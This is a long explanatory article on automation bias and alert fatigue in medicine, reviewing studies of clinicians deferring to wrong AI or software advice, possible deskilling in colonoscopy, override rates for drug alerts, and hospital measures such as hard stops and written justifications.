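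The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients barely changed between the two experiments, even though the drug, useful in the first, was useless in the second. Both ratings are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The doctors seem to have judged the drug by what happened to the patients who got it, without comparing them with those who didn't. The same mistake is easy to make on a ward. A patient with a viral infection gets antibiotics because of an alert and feels better two days later, and the doctor concludes that the alert was right.

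The experiments can't show how much of the doctors' belief in a useless drug came from the AI's labels, because no group of doctors worked without them. People often overrate ineffective treatments when most patients recover anyway, so some of that belief probably would have formed without the labels. Only the gap between the two groups of patients, about 20 points in each experiment, clearly comes from the labels.

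Some of that gap may also be reasonable. A doctor in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, and recovery rates in groups that small can easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance. If the doctor assumed the AI had been validated on thousands of patients, one session's experience was weak evidence against it. Vinas and colleagues didn't tell participants whether the AI had been tested, and acknowledge that many probably assumed it had. Participants' self-reported trust in the AI made no measurable difference to how often they gave the drug, so asking doctors whether they trust a system may not identify those it misleads.

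### Why a better system's errors are harder to catch

More accurate software makes fewer errors, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that clinicians become less able to notice the ones that remain. One reason is that they get less practice at finding them. A doctor who checks 20 recommendations from a system that is wrong one time in five will find several mistakes, while a doctor whose system is wrong one time in a hundred may check all week without finding any. Checking then feels like wasted effort because almost every recommendation is correct.

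The other reason would apply even to a doctor who never got bored. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a check correctly rejects 70% of wrong advice but also rejects 15% of right advice by mistake. For 1,000 recommendations, the results are:

| System | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | How often the doctor is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
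| Right 80% of the time | 200 | 140 | 120 | 54% |
| Right 99% of the time | 10 | 7 | 149 | 4.5% |

A doctor who disagrees with the first system is right slightly more than half the time, but one who disagrees with the second is nearly always wrong. Deferring to the second system is therefore a sensible habit, although it lets through the seven errors that checking had caught. Patients are still better off than with the first system, because a doctor who always defers to the second follows 10 wrong recommendations, while a careful doctor using the first follows 60.

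The remaining errors are probably also harder to recognize individually. Developers can fix obvious mistakes early, such as the LLM's misreading of "fair general condition" in Kenya. A plausible diagnosis that doesn't fit one detail of the patient's history is harder to recognize as wrong, and an LLM can give fluent reasons for it.

### How often wrong advice wins

In their 2012 systematic review of the early medical studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed measuring automation bias by counting "negative consultations," in which a clinician has the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to a wrong answer. This leaves out clinicians who would have been wrong anyway. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the review found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical fields. Their own pathology experiment gave a similar rate of about 7%. Of 560 judgments that the experts made with the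 AI, 38 moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side after the AI gave a wrong estimate.

The 7% figure could be too low or too high as a measure of how often wrong advice misled the experts. It counts all 560 judgments, including many in which the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and experts vary a good deal when they estimate tumor cells by eye, so some of the 38 judgments might have changed after two weeks anyway. There were 19 of these switches with time pressure and 19 without, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

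Experience offers some protection. In the pathology study, experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI. Dratsch and colleagues found a larger difference in 2023, when they asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly, so even they did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

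Comparing wrong advice with right advice doesn't isolate the harm of wrong advice. If the doctor would have struggled with a case alone, part of the difference comes from the benefit of right advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* can separate the two effects because it included scenarios without decision support. Its 120 participants, all in the final two years of medical school, prescribed for nine simulated patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was clearly unsafe for them. In a third of the scenarios the software warned about the unsafe drug, in a third it warned about a safe drug instead, and in the rest it was switched off.

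| Software | Missed the unsafe drug | Withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

For the unsafe drug, the gap in error rates between right and wrong software is 70 percentage points. The students missed the problem in 49% of scenarios with the software off, so wrong advice caused only 29 points of that gap. The other 41 points are errors that the students would have made without the software and that right advice prevents. With the safe drug, the students rarely made the mistake on their own, so wrong advice caused almost the whole gap between 5% and 64%.

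The students had good reason to distrust the software. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open directly from the alert. The software was wrong in half of the scenarios in which it was on. Interruptions and longer medication lists made no clear difference to automation bias, which suggests that overload wasn't the main cause. However, the students missed so many errors in the simple scenarios that the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect.

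### Doctors trained to use AI

These students had little experience with either prescribing or the software. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), later published in NEJM AI, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who should have been better prepared. The physicians came from several medical institutions in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and other diagnostic resources. A randomly chosen half were offered the model's unmodified recommendations. The other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

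Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, grading the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants scored an average of 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

The averages probably understate how much each planted error mattered, because three of the second group's six cases had none. If the doctors did as well on those three as the first group did overall, they scored about 62% on the three with errors, a drop of 23 points. Some of them also never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

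But this trial, like the mammography study, compares wrong advice with right advice. It had no group working without advice, so we can't tell how much of the 23-point drop was harm from wrong advice and how much was the loss of helpful advice. Most of it would be harm if doctors working alone would have scored 80%, but lost help if they would have scored 65%. The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, so we know that wrong advice still misled doctors after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.

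Physicians in the skin study seemed to resist bad advice better than these results would suggest. According to Columbia DBMI, their accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. The results may differ because physicians can compare a photograph with the many rashes they have seen in practice, whereas a written case contains only what its author included. Physicians in the skin study still deferred more when the AI went first, so doctors' resistance to bad advice had limits in both studies.

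Planted errors are also much more common than real ones. Physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in about 8% of AI Consult's answers in the Kenyan clinics, while one group in Qazi's trial was given planted errors in half of its cases. If wrong advice lowered scores by the same 23 points but occurred at the Kenyan rate, the average score would be higher with advice than without it as long as right advice raised scores by more than about 2 points. The average treats all cases as equally important, though, and a few badly wrong answers could matter more than many small improvements.

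It's less clear how the frequency of errors affects a doctor's response to each one. Doctors who see several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious, in which case doctors would be more likely to miss a rare error in practice. The absence of a real patient could make participants either more or less likely to accept wrong advice. They risk nothing by accepting a wrong diagnosis and may not try very hard. But the participants in Qazi's trial had more than 12 minutes per case, which is more than many clinics allow, and nobody waiting outside.

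### The gain from right advice

Judging by the prescribing experiment, software would have to be right at least roughly two-thirds of the time to do more good than harm. Counting both kinds of mistake, the students made about 57 errors per 100 scenarios without software, 14 with correct software and 142 with wrong software. Correct software thus prevented 43 errors, while wrong software added about 86. In practice the threshold would be higher, because most real prescriptions contain no dangerous drug for an alert to catch, while any safe drug can trigger a false alarm.

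Whether AI advice appears to help depends on how researchers measure error. In the pathology experiment, the experts' average error without time pressure fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had the AI's estimates. By that measure the AI helped, even though it was seriously wrong on about half of the images. But it moved 38 judgments from the right side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side, and only 29 from the wrong side to the right. An error that shifts an estimate from 23% to 27% can change the patient's treatment, while a correction from 60% to 50% lowers the average error without affecting what the laboratory does.

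Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found a better balance of benefit and harm among 185 second-year medical students. The students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, talked to an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and the weakest students gained most. The study had no comparison group that ranked the diagnoses twice without the chatbot, so some students might have improved just by thinking about the case again.

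The same students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy changed, whether for better or worse, reported more influence than those whose accuracy didn't. So they could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. The pathology experts were more confident with the AI than without it, and those who felt more confident relied on it more. If doctors can't feel the difference between good and bad influence, they need outside evidence to judge which recommendations to doubt. Real clinics can still benefit overall, as Penda's did in Kenya, where clinicians improved with alerts.

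### What happens to skill over time

All of these experiments measure one session, but a hospital may use the same software for years. During that time, clinicians could learn from it or lose the ability to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss, called deskilling, at four Polish colonoscopy centers. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

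In late 2021, the centers introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, as part of a randomized trial. It switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 procedures while the doctors got used to it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

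The 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The larger problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were just as skilled as before. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't fully compare the two groups because the records lacked a reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

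A meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. In Poland, the rate with AI was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without it in the same months but lower than the 28.4% from before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may overstate the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group have already got worse. This could be right, but a change in patients could also have lowered both rates. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so if the doctors did miss more growths, the additional ones they missed were probably less dangerous.

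Even if the drop is real, doctors used to the AI's help may be looking less carefully without it rather than losing skill. Three months seems a short time for someone with 27 years of practice to lose the ability to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the results point to "a genuine change in behavior," and their paper suggests that doctors become less motivated and less focused when they work without the AI. That might be easier to reverse than lost ability, but patients examined without the AI would be no better off. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

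Later evidence from Japan suggests the opposite. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one center for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it, and tracked how often each doctor found adenomas over time. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and the others showed no significant change.

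An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single center and that the research team included developers of the AI. It also says that the Polish decline was strongest among less experienced doctors, but inexperience can't explain the difference because all 19 were highly experienced. A lack of practice can't easily explain it either, since doctors in both countries still did roughly half of their examinations without AI.

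A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that AI may distract doctors with tiny, harmless growths, because doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without it. The letter argues that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the numbers support that, but the matching may have missed differences between the patients. Invasive cancers are often large, so it would be surprising if experienced doctors missed half of them because of markers on a screen. If sicker patients tended to go to the rooms without AI, the overall detection rate there is also a less reliable guide to the doctors' skill.

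The two studies leave it uncertain whether AI erodes skill in colonoscopy, and neither tests the reasoning a doctor uses to question a sepsis alert. But in the earlier model, losing some skill at questioning alerts makes reflecting barely better for patients than complying. With a PPV of 22%, reflecting scored 1.10 and complying 0.64. If the doctor's skill declines until they confirm 80% of true alerts instead of 85%, and reject 50% of false ones instead of 70%, reflecting scores 0.68. Each check still takes the same time, so a busy doctor has little reason to keep checking and gets even less practice.

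Lost skill could also make wrong advice more persuasive. Orson Xu, who led the skin study, told Columbia DBMI that an expert can evaluate an AI's explanation against existing knowledge, while for someone less experienced "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence." A doctor whose knowledge has faded would become more like the less experienced person, perhaps without noticing. When the software is down or misses a patient, the doctor has no explanation to evaluate and has to find the problem alone.

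## Why clinicians override most alerts

The doctors in those experiments often accepted advice they should have questioned. But doctors usually dismiss rule-based alerts, such as warnings about drug interactions, within seconds. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One described recognizing each kind of pop-up and closing it without reading on: "it's an ECG one, cancel." A doctor who does this neither complies with the alert nor reflects on it.

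### How often clinicians override alerts

Over three years at one 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of these overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. The table compares results for the teaching hospital's inpatients with those from an intensive care study and an outpatient study, showing first the share of alerts that clinicians overrode and then the share of those overrides that reviewers considered appropriate.

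| Alert type | Inpatients | Intensive care | Outpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 82% / 97% | 84% / 83% | 77% / 92% |
| Drug interaction | 68% / 62% | 92% / 82% | 60% / 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 52% / 98% | not studied | 29% / 82% |
| Kidney function | no figure / 2% | 97% / 88% | 78% / 12% |
| Patient's age | no figure / 26% | 2% / 14% | 79% / 39% |

Newer figures vary just as much. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025). In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), they overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. At the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing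 Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), the lowest-level reminders stopped 517 of 52,146 questionable prescriptions, or 1%.

### How reviewers judge an override

In the intensive care study, two pharmacists independently judged 2,448 overrides against criteria written in advance for each type of alert, such as whether the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. They applied the criteria consistently, agreeing 92% of the time and settling the rest by discussion or with a physician's help. Other research teams wrote different criteria, which may explain part of the gap between 12% and 82% for interaction alerts.

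Alerts also differ between record systems. The hospital in the intensive care study replaced its own system with a commercial one in 2015, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Half of the overridden kidney alerts now concerned electrolytes such as potassium. The old system had not flagged these, and the researchers considered them clinically insignificant, so doctors were right to override them. A high share of appropriate overrides is therefore mainly a sign of poor alerts, and only weak evidence that doctors read them carefully.

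A high override rate isn't good evidence of carelessness either. In the blood pressure study, clinicians had to choose a reason for each override. In 650 of the 742 overrides, they chose to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those clinicians may have been starting to reflect on the alert, although the log doesn't show whether they did what they chose.

Even the clinicians who override alerts most often can be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care and sampled overrides from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. Many of the other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as serotonin syndrome (a toxic reaction to some drug combinations) or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

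Acceptance can be misleading too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many physicians dropped an order after an alert and then placed it again, so the study counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A study that looked only at the first click would count these physicians as having followed the advice.

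### Why so many alerts are unhelpful

Most rule-based alerts have a low positive predictive value (PPV) because the software lacks information that the doctor has. In the intensive care study, 99 of the 248 overridden alerts for an exact allergy match concerned acetaminophen (paracetamol). The record listed an allergy to acetaminophen alone in only 10 of those cases. In the others, it listed a combination product, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, and the patient may have reacted only to the opioid.

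Clinicians often override even alerts labeled as severe. At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. About half of the alerts concerned one pairing of blood thinners. Doctors often order a new blood thinner while stopping the old one, and software that treats both orders as active will warn about a combination the patient never receives.

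Kidney alerts at another hospital had similar gaps. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing?* (2021) reports that the alerts didn't calculate the patient's kidney function, suggest a dose or allow for dialysis. Doctors overrode all of these alerts for a year.

Many alerts also repeat information clinicians have already seen. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians around New York City. Each year, a typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts and more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Roughly a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

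Other alerts arrive after the decision has been made. Patient Safety Solutions cites a study of patients with kidney disease in which alerts about new prescriptions had an effect 55.6% of the time, compared with 10.3% for alerts about drugs that patients were already taking. In the painkiller study, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before and about 4% when the patient hadn't. Some clinicians may have been reluctant to undo an old decision, but a patient's history with a drug is also evidence about its safety. The severity of the genetic risk mattered much less, with override rates of 30% for the higher-risk group and 39% for the lower-risk one.

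Sometimes the alert reaches a person who didn't make the decision. Junior doctors in Australia often enter orders for their seniors, and one told Newton and colleagues, "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it." When an alert went to a whole team, each doctor could assume someone else would deal with it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert meant for emergency departments that accidentally went off when outpatient clinicians opened a patient's record.

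The junior doctors also blamed workload, especially on ward rounds and after-hours shifts, when pagers, calls and messages compete with alerts for their attention. Ancker and colleagues found no link between how many patients a clinician saw in a year and how many alerts the clinician accepted. But yearly totals don't measure how clinicians respond to alerts in a busy hour, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

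### Fifty alerts a day

Suppose a clinician sees 50 alerts a day and 2 of them should change a patient's treatment, a positive predictive value of 4%. If opening the chart and checking an alert properly takes two minutes, checking all 50 takes 100 minutes, or 50 minutes for each alert that matters.

Clinicians spend far less time than that. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds per alert. At that speed, 50 alerts take about four minutes.

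A clinician could also glance at each alert for ten seconds and check only the ten that look most plausible. Suppose the glance picks out 80% of the alerts that matter and, as in the earlier model, a full check confirms 85% of true alerts:

| Response | Time per day | Important alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss all 50 | 4 minutes | 0 of 2 |
| Glance at all 50, check 10 | 28 minutes | 1.4 of 2 |
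| Check all 50 | 100 minutes | 1.7 of 2 |

Glancing at alerts first gives most of the benefit of checking everything in little more than a quarter of the time. But this works only if clinicians can distinguish the important alerts at a glance. Doctors in Newton's study said that allergy and interaction alerts often looked the same, and that when up to ten alerts appeared at once, they struggled to tell which were worth stopping for.

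The share of overrides rated appropriate is also a poor measure of clinicians' judgment. In this example, a clinician who dismisses all 50 alerts unread is right 48 times, so reviewers would rate 96% of the overrides as appropriate. Researchers would also need to review accepted alerts to find out whether clinicians can tell good alerts from bad ones, but many studies review only the overrides.

### A bias or a sensible habit?

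Ignoring alerts that are wrong 96% of the time can be sensible. With the values used in the earlier model, checking every alert does more harm than good when the PPV is below about 10%. At a PPV of 4%, checking them all would be worthwhile only if acting on a true alert did about 13 times as much good as acting on a false one did harm. Preventing a fatal allergic reaction could easily do that much good, but preventing a harmless duplicate prescription would not. A doctor should therefore dismiss some types of alert quickly and take others seriously.

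Doctors' responses to alerts depend to some extent on the patient. In the intensive care study, doctors overrode only 2% of the alerts warning that a drug was unsuitable for an older patient. The researchers suggested that these alerts may have been the most specific to the patient. In the painkiller study, doctors also responded very differently depending on the patient's history.

The kidney alerts that doctors always overrode are evidence of a less selective habit of overriding. There were 42,195 of these alerts in a year, including 5,095 that advised avoiding a drug altogether. Reviewers examined a sample of those 5,095 and found that about 30% had gone off for a good reason. Some of these may still have been reasonable to override, but the reviewers judged almost a quarter of the overrides in the sample inappropriate.

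*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* makes it even harder to defend dismissal as an adaptation to bad alerts. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, yet reviewers considered only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. Prescribers who had received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the others. Perhaps prescribers had learned to dismiss alerts because so many elsewhere in the system were poor. Some of the junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that irrelevant alerts had made them suspicious of alerts in general.

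Experience may not correct the habit, because dismissing a true alert usually has no visible consequence. In the intensive care study, reviewers looked for later injuries, including possible ones, from the drug that the alert concerned. They found 16.5 for every 100 inappropriate overrides after which the patient received the drug, so doctors saw nothing go wrong after about five in six of these overrides.

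That rate was still six times the rate after appropriate overrides, which was 2.74 per 100. Most of the injuries were abnormal heart tracings, and reviewers were certain the drug was to blame in only 4 of 56 cases. One patient, whose heart rhythm measurement was already abnormal on admission, received a sedating antidepressant despite an interaction alert. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. Reviewers judged that the drug combination might have contributed.

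Judging by the published rates, roughly three-quarters of the 56 injuries followed appropriate overrides, because these were so much more common than inappropriate ones. Most of these injuries would probably still have happened even if doctors had heeded every alert that reviewers thought they should. A reasonable decision to give a risky drug sometimes harms the patient, and in intensive care there may be no safer option.

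### How response declines with exposure

Researchers explain alert fatigue in two main ways. Clinicians may receive more alerts than they can sort through, or they may gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations and found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate had almost no room to fall.

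A larger study also suggests that physicians respond less to an alert when they see more alerts overall. Murad (2021), in *Decline in Physicians' Response to a Non-Interruptive Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined 55,649 visits at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which a questionnaire suggested that the patient was depressed. After adjustment for differences among physicians and among patients, physicians who had seen the fewest alerts of any kind in the previous 90 days used the depression alert in 39.3% of visits, compared with 19.8% for those who had seen the most. Use of the alert also began to fall after the health system added a batch of other alerts in June 2019. However, Murad counted only clicks inside the alert, so a physician who treated the depression without clicking would be recorded as not responding.

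Some evidence does suggest that clinicians gradually pay less attention to a single alert. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for allergy alerts at two large medical centers rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Doctors may have become less attentive, but the alerts may also have become less relevant.

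Attention can also fall within a single day. The Australian doctors reported more fatigue at the end of a shift, and at the beginning, when they didn't yet know enough about the patients to respond well. A trial published in Nature Medicine found a similar decline with SHAKED, a system of several LLMs that advised doctors in an emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that use fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks, and that each additional hour on shift lowered the odds of a doctor opening the tool by 28%. If a doctor had an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift, the chance would be about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

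Doctors had to open SHAKED themselves, so the decline in use isn't alert fatigue in the usual sense. Use may have fallen over the four weeks partly because the novelty wore off, and doctors late in a shift may have had fewer new patients to ask about. Poor advice is an unlikely explanation, because expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled answers as clinically appropriate. Doctors were more likely to use the tool for radiology consultations, which suggests they still consulted it when they expected the answer to be worth the time.

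## What happens when clinicians are pressed to act on alerts

A hospital whose doctors dismiss most alerts can make dismissal harder by blocking the order, requiring a written reason that colleagues will see, or tracking how often each clinician acts on the advice. Clinicians usually follow more alerts as a result. But the pressure also falls on doctors who have checked an alert and found it wrong, so patients benefit only if most of the additional alerts that clinicians follow are correct.

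### Blocking the order

In August 2006, two University of Pennsylvania hospitals began a randomized trial of an alert that was nearly a hard stop on prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin thins the blood, and adding the antibiotic makes bleeding much more likely. Brian Strom, who led the trial, calls this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter," according to Penn Medicine. That made it better suited to a near-hard stop than the minor interactions whose warnings doctors usually dismiss.

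The trial described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to two groups. In one group, a pop-up blocked the order with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To proceed, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. The other group saw no pop-up and worked under the existing policy, in which a pharmacist phoned clinicians who had prescribed both drugs.

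The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the pop-up group and after 20 of the 148 orders that would have set off the alert (13.5%) in the other group. The pop-up worked best in its first three months and gradually became less effective, though it still made a difference at the end.

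The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the pop-up group had not received treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, was not given it preventively. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. None of the four was harmed. The board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the comparison group, because it was so sure the alert would work.

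The trial covered thousands of prescriptions, but the alerts concerned only 52 patients in the pop-up group, so the four who had a delay were about one in 13. The trial's measure of success could not detect this problem, because a doctor who gave up on an antibiotic that the patient needed would have counted as giving the desired response. The trial also didn't establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

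A hard stop raises C, the cost of acting on a false alert in the earlier model. A doctor who knows an ordinary alert is wrong can dismiss it in seconds, but has to find someone to lift a hard stop while the patient waits. The two hospitals kept the pharmacist's phone call instead. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

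### Asking for a reason that colleagues can see

Accountable justification lets doctors decide what to order but makes their decision visible to colleagues. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes the procedure for a trial on antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections. When clinicians prescribed an antibiotic for a diagnosis that didn't call for one, such as a common cold, an alert summarized the guideline and prompted them to give a reason in their own words. The reason went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If they left the box empty, a note that no justification was given went into the record instead. Neither entry was added if they canceled the prescription.

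MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports the results, which Meeker and colleagues published in 2016. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among clinicians who had to give a reason. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, perhaps because those clinicians knew someone was studying their prescriptions. The alert therefore accounts for only about 7 of the 18 percentage points. A separate group received emails comparing their prescribing with the best performers', and their rate fell from 19.9% to 3.7%, about 5 points more than in the control group.

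The effect of having to give a reason did not last. A year after the trial ended, only the clinicians who had received peer comparisons were still doing significantly better than the control group, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. Clinicians who had to give a reason may have held back prescriptions to avoid the alert, without changing their minds about antibiotics.

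A later trial at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago used similar alerts to reduce unnecessary care for older patients. An alert about prostate cancer blood tests for men aged 76 and over began, "You are ordering a test that no guideline recommends" (HealthDay, *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*). Medical Xpress (2024) reports that after 18 months, clinicians with the alerts ordered 8.7 fewer of these tests a year per 100 patients than clinicians who received only education. Unnecessary urine tests fell by 5.5 per 100 and overtreatment of diabetes by 1.4. Emergency visits for urinary infections or high blood sugar did not increase. In the year after the alerts stopped, the effect lasted for urine tests but not for prostate tests, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025).

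The written reasons are one of the few records of why clinicians rejected an alert. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* analyzes 560 of them from pilot studies on opioids, risky drug combinations and overtesting. The average reason was 29 characters long. Many gave only a diagnosis, such as "anxiety," or a stock phrase, such as "benefits outweigh risk." One clinician wrote only that they were covering for a colleague. In about a third of cases, clinicians wrote nothing and accepted a note in the record that they had given no justification.

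Three physicians rated whether each reason was clinically appropriate and classified 65% as uncertain. They saw only the text, so they couldn't tell whether a terse reason followed a long conversation with the patient. A written reason is therefore weak evidence of reflection, although it gives the hospital more information than a choice from a list. Some reasons showed that the alert was at fault. For example, urine-test alerts went off for women who did have urinary symptoms, because nobody had entered the symptoms where the software checked for them.

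Clinicians can also avoid the question. The antibiotic alert depended on the diagnosis the clinician entered, so recording a cold as a bacterial infection would have kept it from appearing. In their research review *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems*, Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers (2022) found that workarounds like this are common and often endanger patients. A false diagnosis would also mislead the next doctor who reads the chart.

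Researchers are now using machine-learning predictions to trigger this kind of pressure. In a trial described in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, clinicians have to justify certain opioid prescriptions if a model has rated the patient at elevated risk of overdose. The antibiotic alert cited a guideline, which a doctor could dispute by pointing to a fact about the patient. A risk score is harder to rebut, so some doctors may drop a reasonable prescription because they can't explain why the score is wrong.

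### AI Consult and the visits that ended in red

Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi have tried a softer kind of pressure with AI Consult, a tool that advises on almost everything a primary care clinician does. Clinicians used the first version, which ran only on request, in about 60% of visits. The second version checks every visit automatically and shows green for no concerns, yellow for optional advice, or red for problems that the clinician must acknowledge.

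Korom and colleagues explain that Penda sets the alert thresholds by describing them to the model and giving it examples. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because no examination is complete without them. Gaps in the patient's history at first triggered too many red alerts, and clinicians would have had to take notes completely differently to fix them all, so Penda relaxed that threshold. Whether an alert is red therefore depends partly on what Penda can reasonably ask of its staff.

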